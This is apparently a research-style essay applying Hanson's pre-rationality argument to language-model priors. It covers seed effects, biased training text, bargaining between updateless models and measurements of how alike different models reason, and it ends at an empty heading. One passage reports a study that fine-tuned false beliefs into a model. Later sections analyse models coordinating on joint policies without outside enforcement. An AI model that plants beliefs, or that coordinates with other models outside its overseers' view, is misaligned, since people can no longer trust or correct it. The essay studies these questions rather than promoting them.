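A model can know a good deal about where its prior came from, because developers often publish how they trained it and textbooks explain that training starts from random numbers. Suppose a model learns that a second model gives some event a different prior probability only because the developers used a different *random seed*, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training text. Neither model seems to have a reason to trust its own figure over the other's. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) argued that rational agents who agree enough about how their priors arose must have the same prior. The paper is about people, but Wei Dai and Abram Demski later applied the argument to artificial agents.

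### Beliefs about where priors come from

In economists' usual models, each agent's prior is fixed across all possible states of the world, so no agent can be uncertain about anyone's prior or assign probabilities to how it came about. Hanson allows for this uncertainty by enlarging the set of states. An ordinary state ω specifies facts such as how a coin lands. A state in the larger model is a pair (ω, p), where p = (p₁, …, p_N) lists the priors that the N agents received. Because the priors are now part of the state, an agent can consider some assignments of them more likely than others.

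A *pre-prior* is a probability distribution over these pairs. Agent i's pre-prior, q_i, represents what the agent would have believed about the origin of priors before it had one, and different agents may have different pre-priors. Hanson's pre-rationality condition is

$$q_i(E\mid p_1,\dots,p_N)=p_i(E)$$

for every ordinary event E. If we condition agent i's pre-prior on who received which prior, we must get agent i's own prior back.

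Only agent i's prior appears on the right-hand side, so once that prior is given, the other agents' priors carry no further information about E. Agent i's own prior is informative because, according to its pre-prior, agent i would have received a higher probability for E only in circumstances where E was more likely.

Hanson applies this condition to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must think that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only if a finite universe was more likely, and that the other's prior doesn't depend on the truth in this way. If either thinks that their priors were just as likely to have been swapped whether or not the universe is finite, the condition rules out their disagreement.

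### A coin that assigns optimism

An example adapted from one of Dai's shows how the condition works. A programmer builds two machines to forecast the toss of a target coin. One machine will get an optimistic prior, which gives heads a 60% probability, and the other a pessimistic prior, which gives it 40%. The programmer tosses a second coin, the assignment coin, to decide which machine gets which prior. The table shows the probability of heads on the target coin that each machine's pre-prior must contain.

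| Assignment coin | Who is optimistic | Machine 1's pre-prior | Machine 2's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Machine 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Tails | Machine 2 | 40% | 60% |

Machine 1 must believe that the two coins tend to match, and machine 2 that they tend to differ. This disagreement is the "origin dispute" of the paper's title. If both machines accept that the coins are independent, the assignment coin can't affect the odds on the target coin. Machine 1's pre-prior then contains a single probability of heads, which would have to be both 60% and 40%. The machines can satisfy the condition only if their priors were already the same.

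The difference would affect how updateless machines act. Suppose Omega tosses the target coin and will pay $1,000 on heads to any machine that would have paid $1,000 on tails. The expected value of being willing to pay is +$200 under the optimistic prior and −$200 under the pessimistic one. So the machine with the optimistic prior pays and the one with the pessimistic prior refuses, because of a coin unrelated to Omega's.

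Some philosophers would see nothing wrong with the machines keeping different priors. *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity* describes their view that several different probabilities can be fully rational given the same evidence. Hanson's argument assumes that each machine might have received the other's prior, but it doesn't assume that these philosophers are wrong. If machine 1's pre-prior gave no weight to its having received machine 2's prior, the condition would not apply to that possibility, and machine 1 could keep its own prior.

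### A rational machine that fails the condition

Dai wrote two posts about the paper, which Demski reviews in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. Dai considers a machine that wakes up optimistic and learns from its programmer about the assignment coin. It concludes that the target coin would have had a 60% chance of heads whichever way the assignment coin had landed. The machine breaks no law of probability and can still maximise expected utility. But it isn't pre-rational, because if the assignment coin had landed the other way, its prior would have been 40% while its pre-prior would still have been 60%.

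In the discussion, Hanson suggested that such a machine should adopt whatever prior follows from its pre-prior. Dai answered that this would be 60%, which the machine already believes, so nothing would change. A pessimistic machine that reasoned the same way would stay at 40%. Dai complained that the condition doesn't specify what an agent should do when it finds that it violates the condition.

A commenter proposed a case in which violating pre-rationality seems right. The prize in a lottery with 1,000 tickets is a kit for building an AI. Rational Riana wins and builds an AI that gives any ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If Superstitious Sally had won, her AI would have given her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. Riana's AI knows this and thinks Sally's AI would have been mistaken. Hanson agreed that an agent who thinks "a crazy programmer would have given me crazy beliefs" is not pre-rational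 by his definition. He said his aim was to show that sane people who all believe each other sane cannot agree to disagree. That claim is narrower, and someone must still decide which origins count as sane.

Drawing on updatelessness, Dai suggested a way for the optimistic machine to change its mind. The optimist and its pessimistic counterpart are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 50%, the only figure that is its own mirror image, the other would have done the same. To see why they might move, suppose that a machine forecasting heads with probability x pays a penalty of $100 × (x − y)², where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the chance of heads is 60%, as the optimist believes, then forecasting x costs an average of $100 × (x − 0.6)² more than the best forecast.

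| Forecasts | Optimist's extra cost | Pessimist's extra cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its prior | $0 | $4 | $2 |
| Both move to 50% | $1 | $1 | **$1** |

These are the optimist's own estimates, and the pessimist's are the same with the roles reversed. So each machine gains according to its own prior, provided it cares about the costs its counterpart would have faced in a world that didn't come about. An updateful machine that knows it is the optimist expects only to lose $1. Dai wasn't sure that the machines' beliefs would have to change, since updateless agents might get the same benefit by choosing their actions together.

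Dai also suggested that Riana's AI and Sally's AI could both gain by moving their priors towards each other. But if they met halfway, Riana's AI would give a lottery ticket a 5% chance of winning, about fifty times the correct figure. An AI that has good reason to think the other's prior is badly wrong should be reluctant to make this trade, whatever the other AI would do in return.

In a second post, Dai objected that the argument seems to prove too much. If an agent should treat its prior as something it happened to receive, perhaps it should treat its utility function the same way, and then all agents should have the same values. Hanson replied that values are about the agent but beliefs are about the world, so beliefs shouldn't change when only the agent changes. That distinction is less clear for a model trained by reinforcement learning, since the training objective doesn't separate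 odds from rewards.

### Repairing a damaged prior

Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with Dai's optimistic machine, even though it breaks no law of probability. In Demski's reading, Hanson doesn't claim that whatever process creates an agent is rational. The condition applies after the agent has taken account of some background information B about its origins:

$$q_i(E\mid p_1,\dots,p_N,B)=p_i(E\mid B)$$

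Suppose there were a gene for optimism, and B described how people inherit it. Siblings draw their genes at random, so a person who learns B should move towards the average optimism of the species. Any differences in optimism that remain should be ones the person can regard as tracking the truth.

Demski gives an example in which a machine could do this. Cosmic rays occasionally strike its memory and alter its beliefs, which in effect gives it a new prior. Its designers can't prevent this, but they can give it beliefs that lead it to repair the damage when it finds evidence of a strike, as long as the damage isn't too great. Here B is the fact that a cosmic ray hit a particular memory cell. The repair works because the designers decided in advance which changes count as damage. Dai's machine has no such instructions, and Demski admits he has no idea how the repair should work in general.

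A further difficulty is that nobody supposes an agent ever held a pre-prior. Gul doubted that anyone ever held even the prior in Aumann's models. Demski asks why an agent should change its actual beliefs to satisfy a condition on beliefs it doesn't have. A better condition would refer only to the agent's actual prior and specify which priors lead to the right repair on learning B. Hanson replied that researchers have to collect constraints on rationality one at a time, and that a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point is too much to ask. Demski partly agreed, since John Nash proposed an equilibrium for games long before anyone could explain how players might reach it. But if nobody ever finds a way for agents to become pre-rational, Demski would count that against the condition.

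### Averaging bad priors

Moving to the average prior is worthwhile only if it is better than one's own. A commenter on Demski's post doubted that it is. The commenter imagined that everyone rolls a die at birth for each of many propositions and uses a tenth of the roll as their prior probability. The average across the species would be 0.35, but the commenter saw no reason to prefer it to the prior from one's own roll, since an average of worthless predictions is also worthless.

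Another commenter answered that averaging removes noise. If a proposition is true, a rolled probability has an expected squared error of about 0.45, and the average, 0.35, has an error of about 0.42. If it is false, the errors are about 0.15 and 0.12. The average does better in both cases by the variance of the rolls, about 0.03. This depends on using squared error or some other measure that penalises large errors disproportionately. But the first commenter was right that 0.35 contains no information about the propositions. If half of them are true, answering 0.5 every time does better still, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, not those that people share.

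Twelve years after publishing the argument, Hanson returned to it in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. If you learned that someone had put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to reverse the change. In Hanson's summary, anyone who keeps an uncommon prior has to believe that "my prior had special origins", which is hard to reconcile with what we know about genes and culture. A reader asked about someone whose prior had made them certain that God exists until such a change gave them an ordinary one. Few people in that position would want to change back. So a random origin is a reason to look for a better prior, but it doesn't show that the previous one was better.

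### Accidents of training

What follows applies Hanson, Dai and Demski's argument to the training of language models, which they did not discuss. One way to apply the condition is to ask, for each cause of a model's prior, whether that cause would have produced a different belief if the facts had been different.

| Cause of a difference between two models | Depends on the facts? | What the condition suggests |
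|---|---|---|
| Random seed | No | Average over seeds |
| Only one model read a reliable report | Yes | Keep the belief, as information |
| Writers mention heads more than tails | No | Correct for the habit |
| Reward for answers that prove correct | Yes | Keep the belief |
| Reward for cheerful forecasts | No | Discount the belief |

The random seed is the clearest accident because, like the assignment coin, it has no connection with anything the model predicts. Several groups have measured the seed's effect by training the same model repeatedly with different seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty such runs, with models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that training mostly went the same way, apart from a few outliers.

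The agreement is uneven, however. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of same-sized models throughout training, using five of these runs at each of five model sizes. Early on, the models' predictions became more alike as they learned how common each word is. The predictions moved apart when the models began to use context, even though all of them were getting better at predicting text. The larger models' predictions later moved closer together again. On rare words, the models' predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the start. If rare facts behave like rare words, a model's prior depends most on chance for the obscure questions where it has the least evidence.

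*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that runs of a model ten times the size disagree only about 17% to 37% less. The paper measured disagreement by how much pooling the runs' predictions improves them. Pooling removes errors that come from the seed but leaves those that all the runs share, as in the dice example.

Trained models predict better than dice, so pooling their predictions can work well. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed collection of 200 million tokens. They estimated that prediction error would fall to 3.43 as a single model grew ever larger, and to 3.34 as more and more runs of a 300-million-parameter model were pooled. So Hanson's advice to set aside the accidental part of a prior also improves predictions here. But a single model can't easily follow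 it, because it lacks the other runs' predictions, which its developers can get by training those models.

The choice of text is harder to classify. In Hanson's framework, a difference in information is not a difference in priors, so two models that read different reports may disagree until they share what they read. *The Complexity of Agreement* traces people's differences back through their experiences, much as Aumann did, until only their genes are left. For two models with the same design and learning rule, tracing differences back in this way leaves only the random seed.

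But text also reflects the habits of the people who write it. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model they tested favoured heads. Those without instruction tuning usually gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt said the coin had a different bias. These models resemble Dai's optimist, but they have no pessimistic counterparts, so averaging over them would leave the bias in place, and they could all agree and still be wrong.

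A model that knows about this habit of writers could correct for it directly. Evidence also helps. When Gupta and colleagues put a series of tosses in the prompt, the models' estimates moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires. However, *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models often overreact to such evidence and become too confident.

A model's arbitrary tendencies can come from its base model as well as from fine-tuning, where each laboratory chooses its own targets. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two base models, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds. The resulting models resembled others with the same base much more than others with the same fine-tuning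 data, and the seed made only a modest difference. The base models differed in both design and training text, so the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the biases, but it does show that going back to the base model wouldn't remove every arbitrary tendency.

### Telling a model where its belief came from

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came close to carrying out Hanson's experiment with the probe. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs by fine-tuning it on 40,000 invented documents per belief, mixed with ordinary web text. One belief was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and instructed it to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught".

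This instruction lowered the model's belief only slightly, except for some claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. When the researchers put the false claim in the prompt instead of the training, the same instruction lowered belief substantially. So a model can learn that a belief has a bad origin and still keep it. This may still be rational, because the instruction didn't supply the true temperature, and the model had to look for it using the weights that the training had altered. Developers who saved the earlier weights can restore them, as Hanson's victim would want.

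A model that knows about its training therefore has reason to consider how its prior arose, but Hanson's condition doesn't require it to forget what it learned. For example, the result of coin A appeared in the pretraining text. If the coin had landed heads, the text would have reported heads, so the model's certainty about tails depends on the actual result and is fully pre-rational. A pre-rational model conditions its pre-prior on how its training went, whereas a model that was updateless from its pre-prior would not, and would pay Omega for coin A. The condition helps to set the odds for the toss, but it doesn't determine the point from which the model should act updatelessly.

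Pre-rationality also doesn't clearly require models from different laboratories to share a prior. If two training runs differ only in their random seed, it is hard to deny that each model might have been the other. It is more plausible to deny this of models from rival laboratories, just as Hanson's argument from genes may not extend beyond a single species. If neither model treats the other's prior as one it might have received, both can be pre-rational with different priors, and they may still have to deal with each other.

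## Joint policies for models with different priors

When two updateless models have different priors, each follows the policy that is best by its own prior, and the two policies may work badly together. The models could often do better with a *joint policy*, which specifies what each of them does for every observation that either might make.

To act on the same joint policy without a contract, the models must agree enough about which joint policies are good that they can settle on one. Each also needs reason to think that its own choice bears on the other's. Otherwise it could drop its part of the plan and still expect the other to follow through.

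According to *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, updateless policy selection is the best way to use coordination that already exists, such as between one person's decisions at different times, but it doesn't help separate agents start coordinating. Similarities between the agents might help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that different agents may share parts of their decision procedures, or may have found similar solutions to similar problems. Agents might also coordinate by reasoning about each other. If each tried to simulate the other, the simulations would nest without end, but *Acausal normalcy* describes arguments that each could write about the other without this regress.

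### Dividing 100 units

In an example invented here, two models will divide 100 units of a resource, and each wants as much as it can get. An event may or may not happen before the division. A joint policy gives Model 1 x units if the event happens and y units if it doesn't, and gives Model 2 the rest.

Suppose first that both models give the event probability p. Their expected shares are

$$\text{Model 1: }px+(1-p)y\qquad \text{Model 2: }100-\big[px+(1-p)y\big]$$

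These add up to 100 whatever x and y are. With a common prior, then, a joint policy can only divide a fixed expected gain, and making the division depend on the event adds nothing. (If the models disliked risk, they would prefer not to bet, in line with the no-trade theorem.)

Now suppose that Model 1 gives the event probability 0.8 and Model 2 gives it 0.2. If each model values its share by its own prior, the two values add up to

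$$(0.8x+0.2y)+\big[0.2(100-x)+0.8(100-y)\big]=100+0.6(x-y)$$

The total is largest when x is 100 and y is 0, which gives everything to the model whose prior assigned the higher probability to what happened.

| Joint policy | Worth to Model 1 | Worth to Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 |
| 75 to the model that proves right, 25 to the other | 65 | 65 |
| Everything to the model that proves right | **80** | **80** |

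There are still only 100 units to divide. The extra 60 appears only because the models calculate their expected shares using different priors. If they used the same probability, the bet could not beat the equal split for both models.

That might make the agreement look spurious. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers when a group should respect a conclusion that its members reach from different priors. Suppose two politicians with the same tastes both reject a reform in favour of the status quo, though one gives some state of the world a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.3. A group whose probability lies in between can reject the reform too. No probability in between supports the models' bet in this way, because the models want opposite things, so the only argument for the bet is that both models would choose it.

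The models should also talk before they bet, and bet only on whatever disagreement remains. Talking leads agents with a common prior to agree, as with Aumann's coin, but agents with different priors may disagree forever, as *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) notes. If the gap between 0.8 and 0.2 comes from private information, talking will close it. If it comes from a random seed, Hanson's argument gives both models reason to move towards the average, which also leaves them nothing to bet on.

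### Influence shifts to the better predictor

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out the general rule behind such bets. It considers two parties, such as companies or states, who build one machine to act for both. They want a *Pareto optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other. Two models with a joint policy are in much the same position, as long as each can rely on the other to do its part.

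The machine can choose at random between policies, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set. A policy π is then efficient if it maximises, for some weights w₁ and w₂,

$$w_1\,E_1[U_1;\pi]+w_2\,E_2[U_2;\pi]$$

where E₁ and E₂ are expectations by each party's own prior. Each expectation is a sum over what the machine might observe, weighted by how likely that party thought each observation was. So once the machine has observed o, it should choose the action a that maximises

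$$w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1\mid o,a]+w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2\mid o,a]$$

Each party's weight is multiplied by the probability that party gave to the machine's observations, so influence shifts over time towards whoever predicted them better. If the parties have the same beliefs, their weights change by the same factor, so the ratio stays fixed, which is an older result of Harsanyi's.

Suppose the two weights in the example start out equal. If the event happens, their ratio becomes 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and all 100 units go to Model 1. Any starting ratio between 1 to 4 and 4 to 1 leads to the same policy. If each model repeated its prediction for ten separate events and seven happened, Model 1's weight would end up 4⁷/4³ = 256 times Model 2's.

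Critch gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake on red and Bob the whole cake on green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) prove that the robot can't achieve this by maximising a fixed weighting of the two utilities after it sees the colour. With roughly equal weights, it would always cut the cake in half.

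The bet is better than sharing the cake only if Alice and Bob disagree enough. Someone who gives their own colour probability p values the bet at 30p, which is more than the 20 they get from sharing only when p is above 2/3. If Alice and Bob each give their own colour 60%, they should share the cake.

They disagree about what the robot will see, although neither cares about the colour. *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn* (Libgober, 2026) studies a similar disagreement in a sale, where the buyer and seller may expect different signals from the information the buyer chooses to gather. When trade is always efficient, the disagreement raises the price but doesn't prevent the sale.

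Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows the rule. It moves around a grid for two parties who want it to reach different goals. The first party believes that every move works, and the second believes that a move fails 20% of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the agent started towards the second party's goal, then turned towards the first party's after eight successful moves. By then the first party's relative weight had grown by a factor of 1/0.8⁸, or about 6. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had considered that impossible, so its weight fell permanently to zero.

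The rule therefore heavily penalizes overconfidence, which is common in fine-tuned models. Suppose one model gives each of ten events a probability of 0.8 and another gives each 0.99. If eight of the ten happen, the second model's weight relative to the first falls to about 1/73 of what it was. A model that expected to share control under this rule would do better to use its base model's probabilities, if those are better calibrated.

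A party that predicts well also gets more say over the machine's goals, though predicting well doesn't imply having better goals. The theorem describes what parties must accept if they want every available mutual gain. Critch told Filan (2020) in an interview that it isn't meant as advice, and Critch considers some of the likely outcomes bad.

### When the models start from different points

So far, neither model's prior has included the result. Suppose now that the event has happened, that Model 2's pretraining data reported it, and that Model 1 learns of it only from a prompt. If both models use the odds they would have given without this news, the bet is still worth 80 to each, and an updateless Model 2 hands over all 100 units. But if Model 2 is updateless from its base model's beliefs, its prior already includes the event. The bet is then worth nothing to Model 2, and it will accept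 nothing less than an equal split.

The bet also fails if Model 1 is the one whose prior includes the result. Model 1 will then accept when it knows it has won and insist on an equal split when it knows it has lost. By Model 2's prior, agreeing to bet with such a partner is worth

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 50 = 40

while refusing is worth 50. Model 2 can work this out from its own prior and Model 1's policy, without learning how the event turned out. So two models that would both have welcomed the bet can fail to make it because they are updateless from different points.

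Two models can agree to reason from the same stage of training, such as the base model, and still have different priors. If one laboratory collected its training text in March and the other in September, only the second model's prior includes the result of a June election. The models need a shared list of facts to treat as unknown, or a shared cutoff date so that both use only what they know about events before it. They also need probabilities for the facts they set aside, but a model that has always known a result may have no record of how likely it would otherwise have thought it.

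The two models could avoid the problem by betting only on events that neither has learned about yet. Both can then accept the bet based on their current beliefs, and they need updatelessness only to keep to it afterwards. However, they can't make agreements about events that either has already learned about, including all three coin flips if both models know how the coins landed.

The models' interests may also conflict over where to start. *Bargaining over risky assets* finds that once much of the uncertainty is resolved, many contracts stop being worthwhile for one of the parties, so those who make offers beforehand can extract more of the gains. The choice of starting point has a similar effect for updateless models. Model 2 benefits from starting before the event if it has won and after it if it has lost, so if either model knows the result, choosing a starting point is already part of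 the bargain.

An extremely early starting point even changes who the parties to a deal are. Stuart Armstrong's series *Acausal trade* considers deals that agents would make without updating on the fact that they exist. An agent that could have had a different aim might then owe something to agents with that aim who were never built. Armstrong sets such deals aside at the outset because they could turn all acausal trade into maximising a single average of all possible aims. Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would adopt roughly the same veil of ignorance.

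### Choosing among efficient policies

Even with the same starting point, the models have many efficient policies to choose from. Always giving everything to Model 1 is efficient, as Critch notes of the corresponding policy for two parties, but Model 2 would never agree to it. Each model would reject a policy that gives it less than it could get without an agreement, which narrows the choice but still leaves a range of policies that both prefer to no deal.

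Bargaining theory offers rules for picking a joint policy. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) names two prominent ones, Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Nash's rule maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept. If both models would get the same amount without a deal, both rules select the full bet, which is worth 80 to each.

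They differ when the models' positions are unequal. Suppose that without a deal the models would fight over the units, leaving Model 1 with 20 and Model 2 with 60.

| Rule | Model 1's units if the event happens | Model 1's units if it doesn't | Worth to Model 1 | Worth to Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 80.5 | 0 | 64.4 | 83.9 |

Under the second rule, each model gets about 68% of the most it could gain over fighting, which is 65 for Model 1 and 35 for Model 2. If the event happens and each model follows the rule that favours it, Model 1 will claim all 100 units while Model 2 tries to keep 19.5. Their claims conflict even though both models know the same bargaining theory, because that theory describes more than one fair division.

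Soto doubts the usual reply that very capable agents would find a way to avoid such waste, because the difficulty grows with the agents' ability. As a Go program improves, it can beat humans more easily, but not a copy of itself. Better reasoning helps two agents find a deal, but it also helps each look for a slightly larger share.

A model can make excessive demands unprofitable without adopting the other model's idea of fairness. Suppose two models are dividing 100 units, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Model 1 considers an equal split fair, but Model 2 demands 70 units. If Model 1 accepts this demand only 70% of the time, Model 2 gets 49 units on average, which is less than the 50 it would have got by asking for an equal split. This protects Model 1 from exploitation, but if Model 2 sincerely believes that 70 is fair and won't lower its demand, they waste all 100 units 30% of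 the time.

The models' developers could instead agree before release on a bargaining rule and a way to set odds for important dealings. Critch warns that parties to such an agreement may gain by misreporting their beliefs or exaggerating what they could get alone. Someone with a model's weights can check its probabilities directly, although the results may vary with the prompt.

### Whether the loser will pay

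After the event, the losing model knows that it gave up a guaranteed 50 units for nothing. Critch and Russell say that such bets could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties remain willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled. In the grid experiment, Desai and colleagues used 100 simulated runs from each position to estimate what the losing party would expect from the agent at each step. The losing party's expectations stayed high until the agent turned away from that party's goal, then fell sharply. The researchers note that a party may be tempted to stop cooperating at that point.

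An updateless model doesn't give up a policy just because it lost, but it needs reason to think that the other model would have kept to the policy too if it had lost. Suppose that whichever model loses can hand over everything or keep half. Each model, by its own prior, values the four combinations of their choices as follows.

| | The other would pay | The other would keep half |
|---|---|---|
| It would pay | 80 | 40 |
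| It would keep half | 90 | 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, although both models are updateless and both prefer the bet to an equal split. Let s be the probability that the other would pay if this model would, and t the probability that the other would pay if this model wouldn't. Being willing to pay is worth 40 + 40s and keeping half is worth 50 + 40t, so paying is the better policy only when

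$$s-t>\tfrac14$$

Each model's choice must therefore change the other's probability of paying by more than 25 percentage points. A causal reasoner treats the other's policy as fixed, so it sets s equal to t and keeps half. This condition must hold under each model's own prior, and models that disagree about the event may also disagree about how alike they are.

Betting less doesn't lower the threshold, which stays at 25 points with the 75–25 division because the possible gains and losses shrink by the same proportion. Smaller bets help, though, when the loser's only alternative is a costly fight. If fighting would bring the loser 20 units, it has reason to fight when the bet leaves it with nothing, but not when it leaves it with 25.

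Critch worries about fairness as well as stability. In the interview, Critch imagined agreeing to record the conversation with a program that turns out not to respect privacy, and so being harmed by a deal accepted only because of a false belief. A machine that settles bets at every step could keep harming someone in this way indefinitely. Filan replied that the stock market also rewards people who know more, and it has survived. Critch answered that the market has faced revolts too, such as Occupy Wall Street. Critch would like the parties to share information before they commit themselves, so that there are fewer bets to settle and fewer people lose by them. Sharing may also reduce cooperation, because it makes the deal less attractive to anyone who expected to win.

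### Updateless play among several agents

The rule assumes that nobody predicts or copies the machine, which Critch lists as a limitation. Suppose the two models jointly own a machine that plays Omega's game, both think the coin is fair, and it lands tails. The step-by-step form of the rule counts only what follows from tails, where paying just loses $100, so the machine doesn't pay. The earlier form, which scores whole policies by each model's prior, also counts what Omega would have paid on heads, so the machine pays. Updateless models would therefore have to use the earlier form, and Critch knew of no theorem that breaks it into separate steps when others can simulate the machine.

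There is no settled account of how several updateless agents should choose a joint policy when no shared machine enforces it. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that updateless decision theory really makes sense only for a single agent facing no mathematical uncertainty. In games like Chicken, an updateless agent has an advantage over an updateful one, but two updateless agents can't both have that advantage over each other and may end up in a commitment race.

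Work on cooperation between programs gives a partial answer. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* describes the strongest results so far as very limited in scope, because they concern agents designed for particular games. A result would be more convincing if cooperation followed from an agent's general rules of reasoning.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents hold beliefs about their own policy as well as their environment. Unless an agent treats the two as independent, its decision to cooperate can be evidence that a similar agent will cooperate. Groups of agents that reason this way can settle on outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria. But these agents update on what they observe, so the theory doesn't cover how agents with different priors should choose a policy beforehand.

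Updateful models can already bet without a common prior. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes a mechanism in which language models stake amounts on their predictions, and proves that an equilibrium exists even when each model has its own beliefs. In this equilibrium, each model reports its probabilities honestly. It stakes more the further it expects to outscore a benchmark set by the others, and nothing if it expects to fall short. The mechanism collects the stakes and fixes the payoffs, so a model doesn't have to predict whether the others would have paid.

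## How alike different models are, and whether they cooperate because of it

A joint policy that nobody enforces is stable only if each model has reason to expect that if it does its part, the other will too. Copies of the same model have an obvious reason to expect this, but models from different laboratories have a reason only if they reason alike. Researchers have begun to measure how similarly different models reason.

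### The same mistakes and the same metaphors

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so their wrong answers reveal more about how alike they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. One set had 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, and answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

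On the second set, a shared company raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and a shared architecture by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

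Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that models that get a question wrong pick one wrong option 70% of the time and the other two 15% of the time each. Two models that err independently will then agree 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, of the time. Some of the 60% agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share.

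Different models also give similar answers to requests with no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 such requests and compared the responses using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Responses from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. Responses to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

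In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and added 11 other topics. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses about time, but the weaver appeared in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Time was also one of the topics with the least varied responses.

Their main objection was that Jiang and colleagues had used responses to unrelated requests as the baseline, and such responses naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither team asked people to answer the same requests, so we can't tell whether the models are more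 alike than human writers.

### Naming the same city

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming any city or colour. Participants were either just asked for an answer, promised a reward for matching an unseen partner, or promised a reward for differing from one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

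| Partners | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The first column slightly overstates how alike the models are, because only the instructions with rewards told them to think thoroughly. When the researchers added that request to the plain question, agreement across pairs of models fell from 35% to 26%, still well above the human figure.

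The models also adapted to the reward. They chose 1 about 6% of the time when they only had to name a positive number, but 79% of the time when they were rewarded for matching their partner's answer. Adapting this way could help models that must agree on one of several fair divisions without communicating. But both partners in this experiment wanted to match, whereas two bargainers may prefer different divisions.

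Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, ran the same texts through 23 models with public weights and measured how similar each pair's internal representations were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 276 pairs, which included each model with itself, then played games such as dividing a dollar and guessing a partner's secret word from a one-word hint. More similar pairs did better, with correct guesses in the word game rising by about 66% from the least to the most similar pairs. The association persisted when the researchers controlled for model size and differences in performance. Models from the same developer were not always similar, and the lowest score, 0.106, was between two Gemma models of different sizes.

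Potter and colleagues define cooperation broadly enough to include predicting a partner well. In three of their four cooperation games, the models saw each other's choices and reasoning after every round. Similar models may therefore have done better because they predicted each other well, without either treating its own choice as evidence about the other's.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models from several developers and generations in 38 games. The models were similarly rational when they competed, but how much they cooperated varied by developer and generation.

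### Where the resemblance comes from

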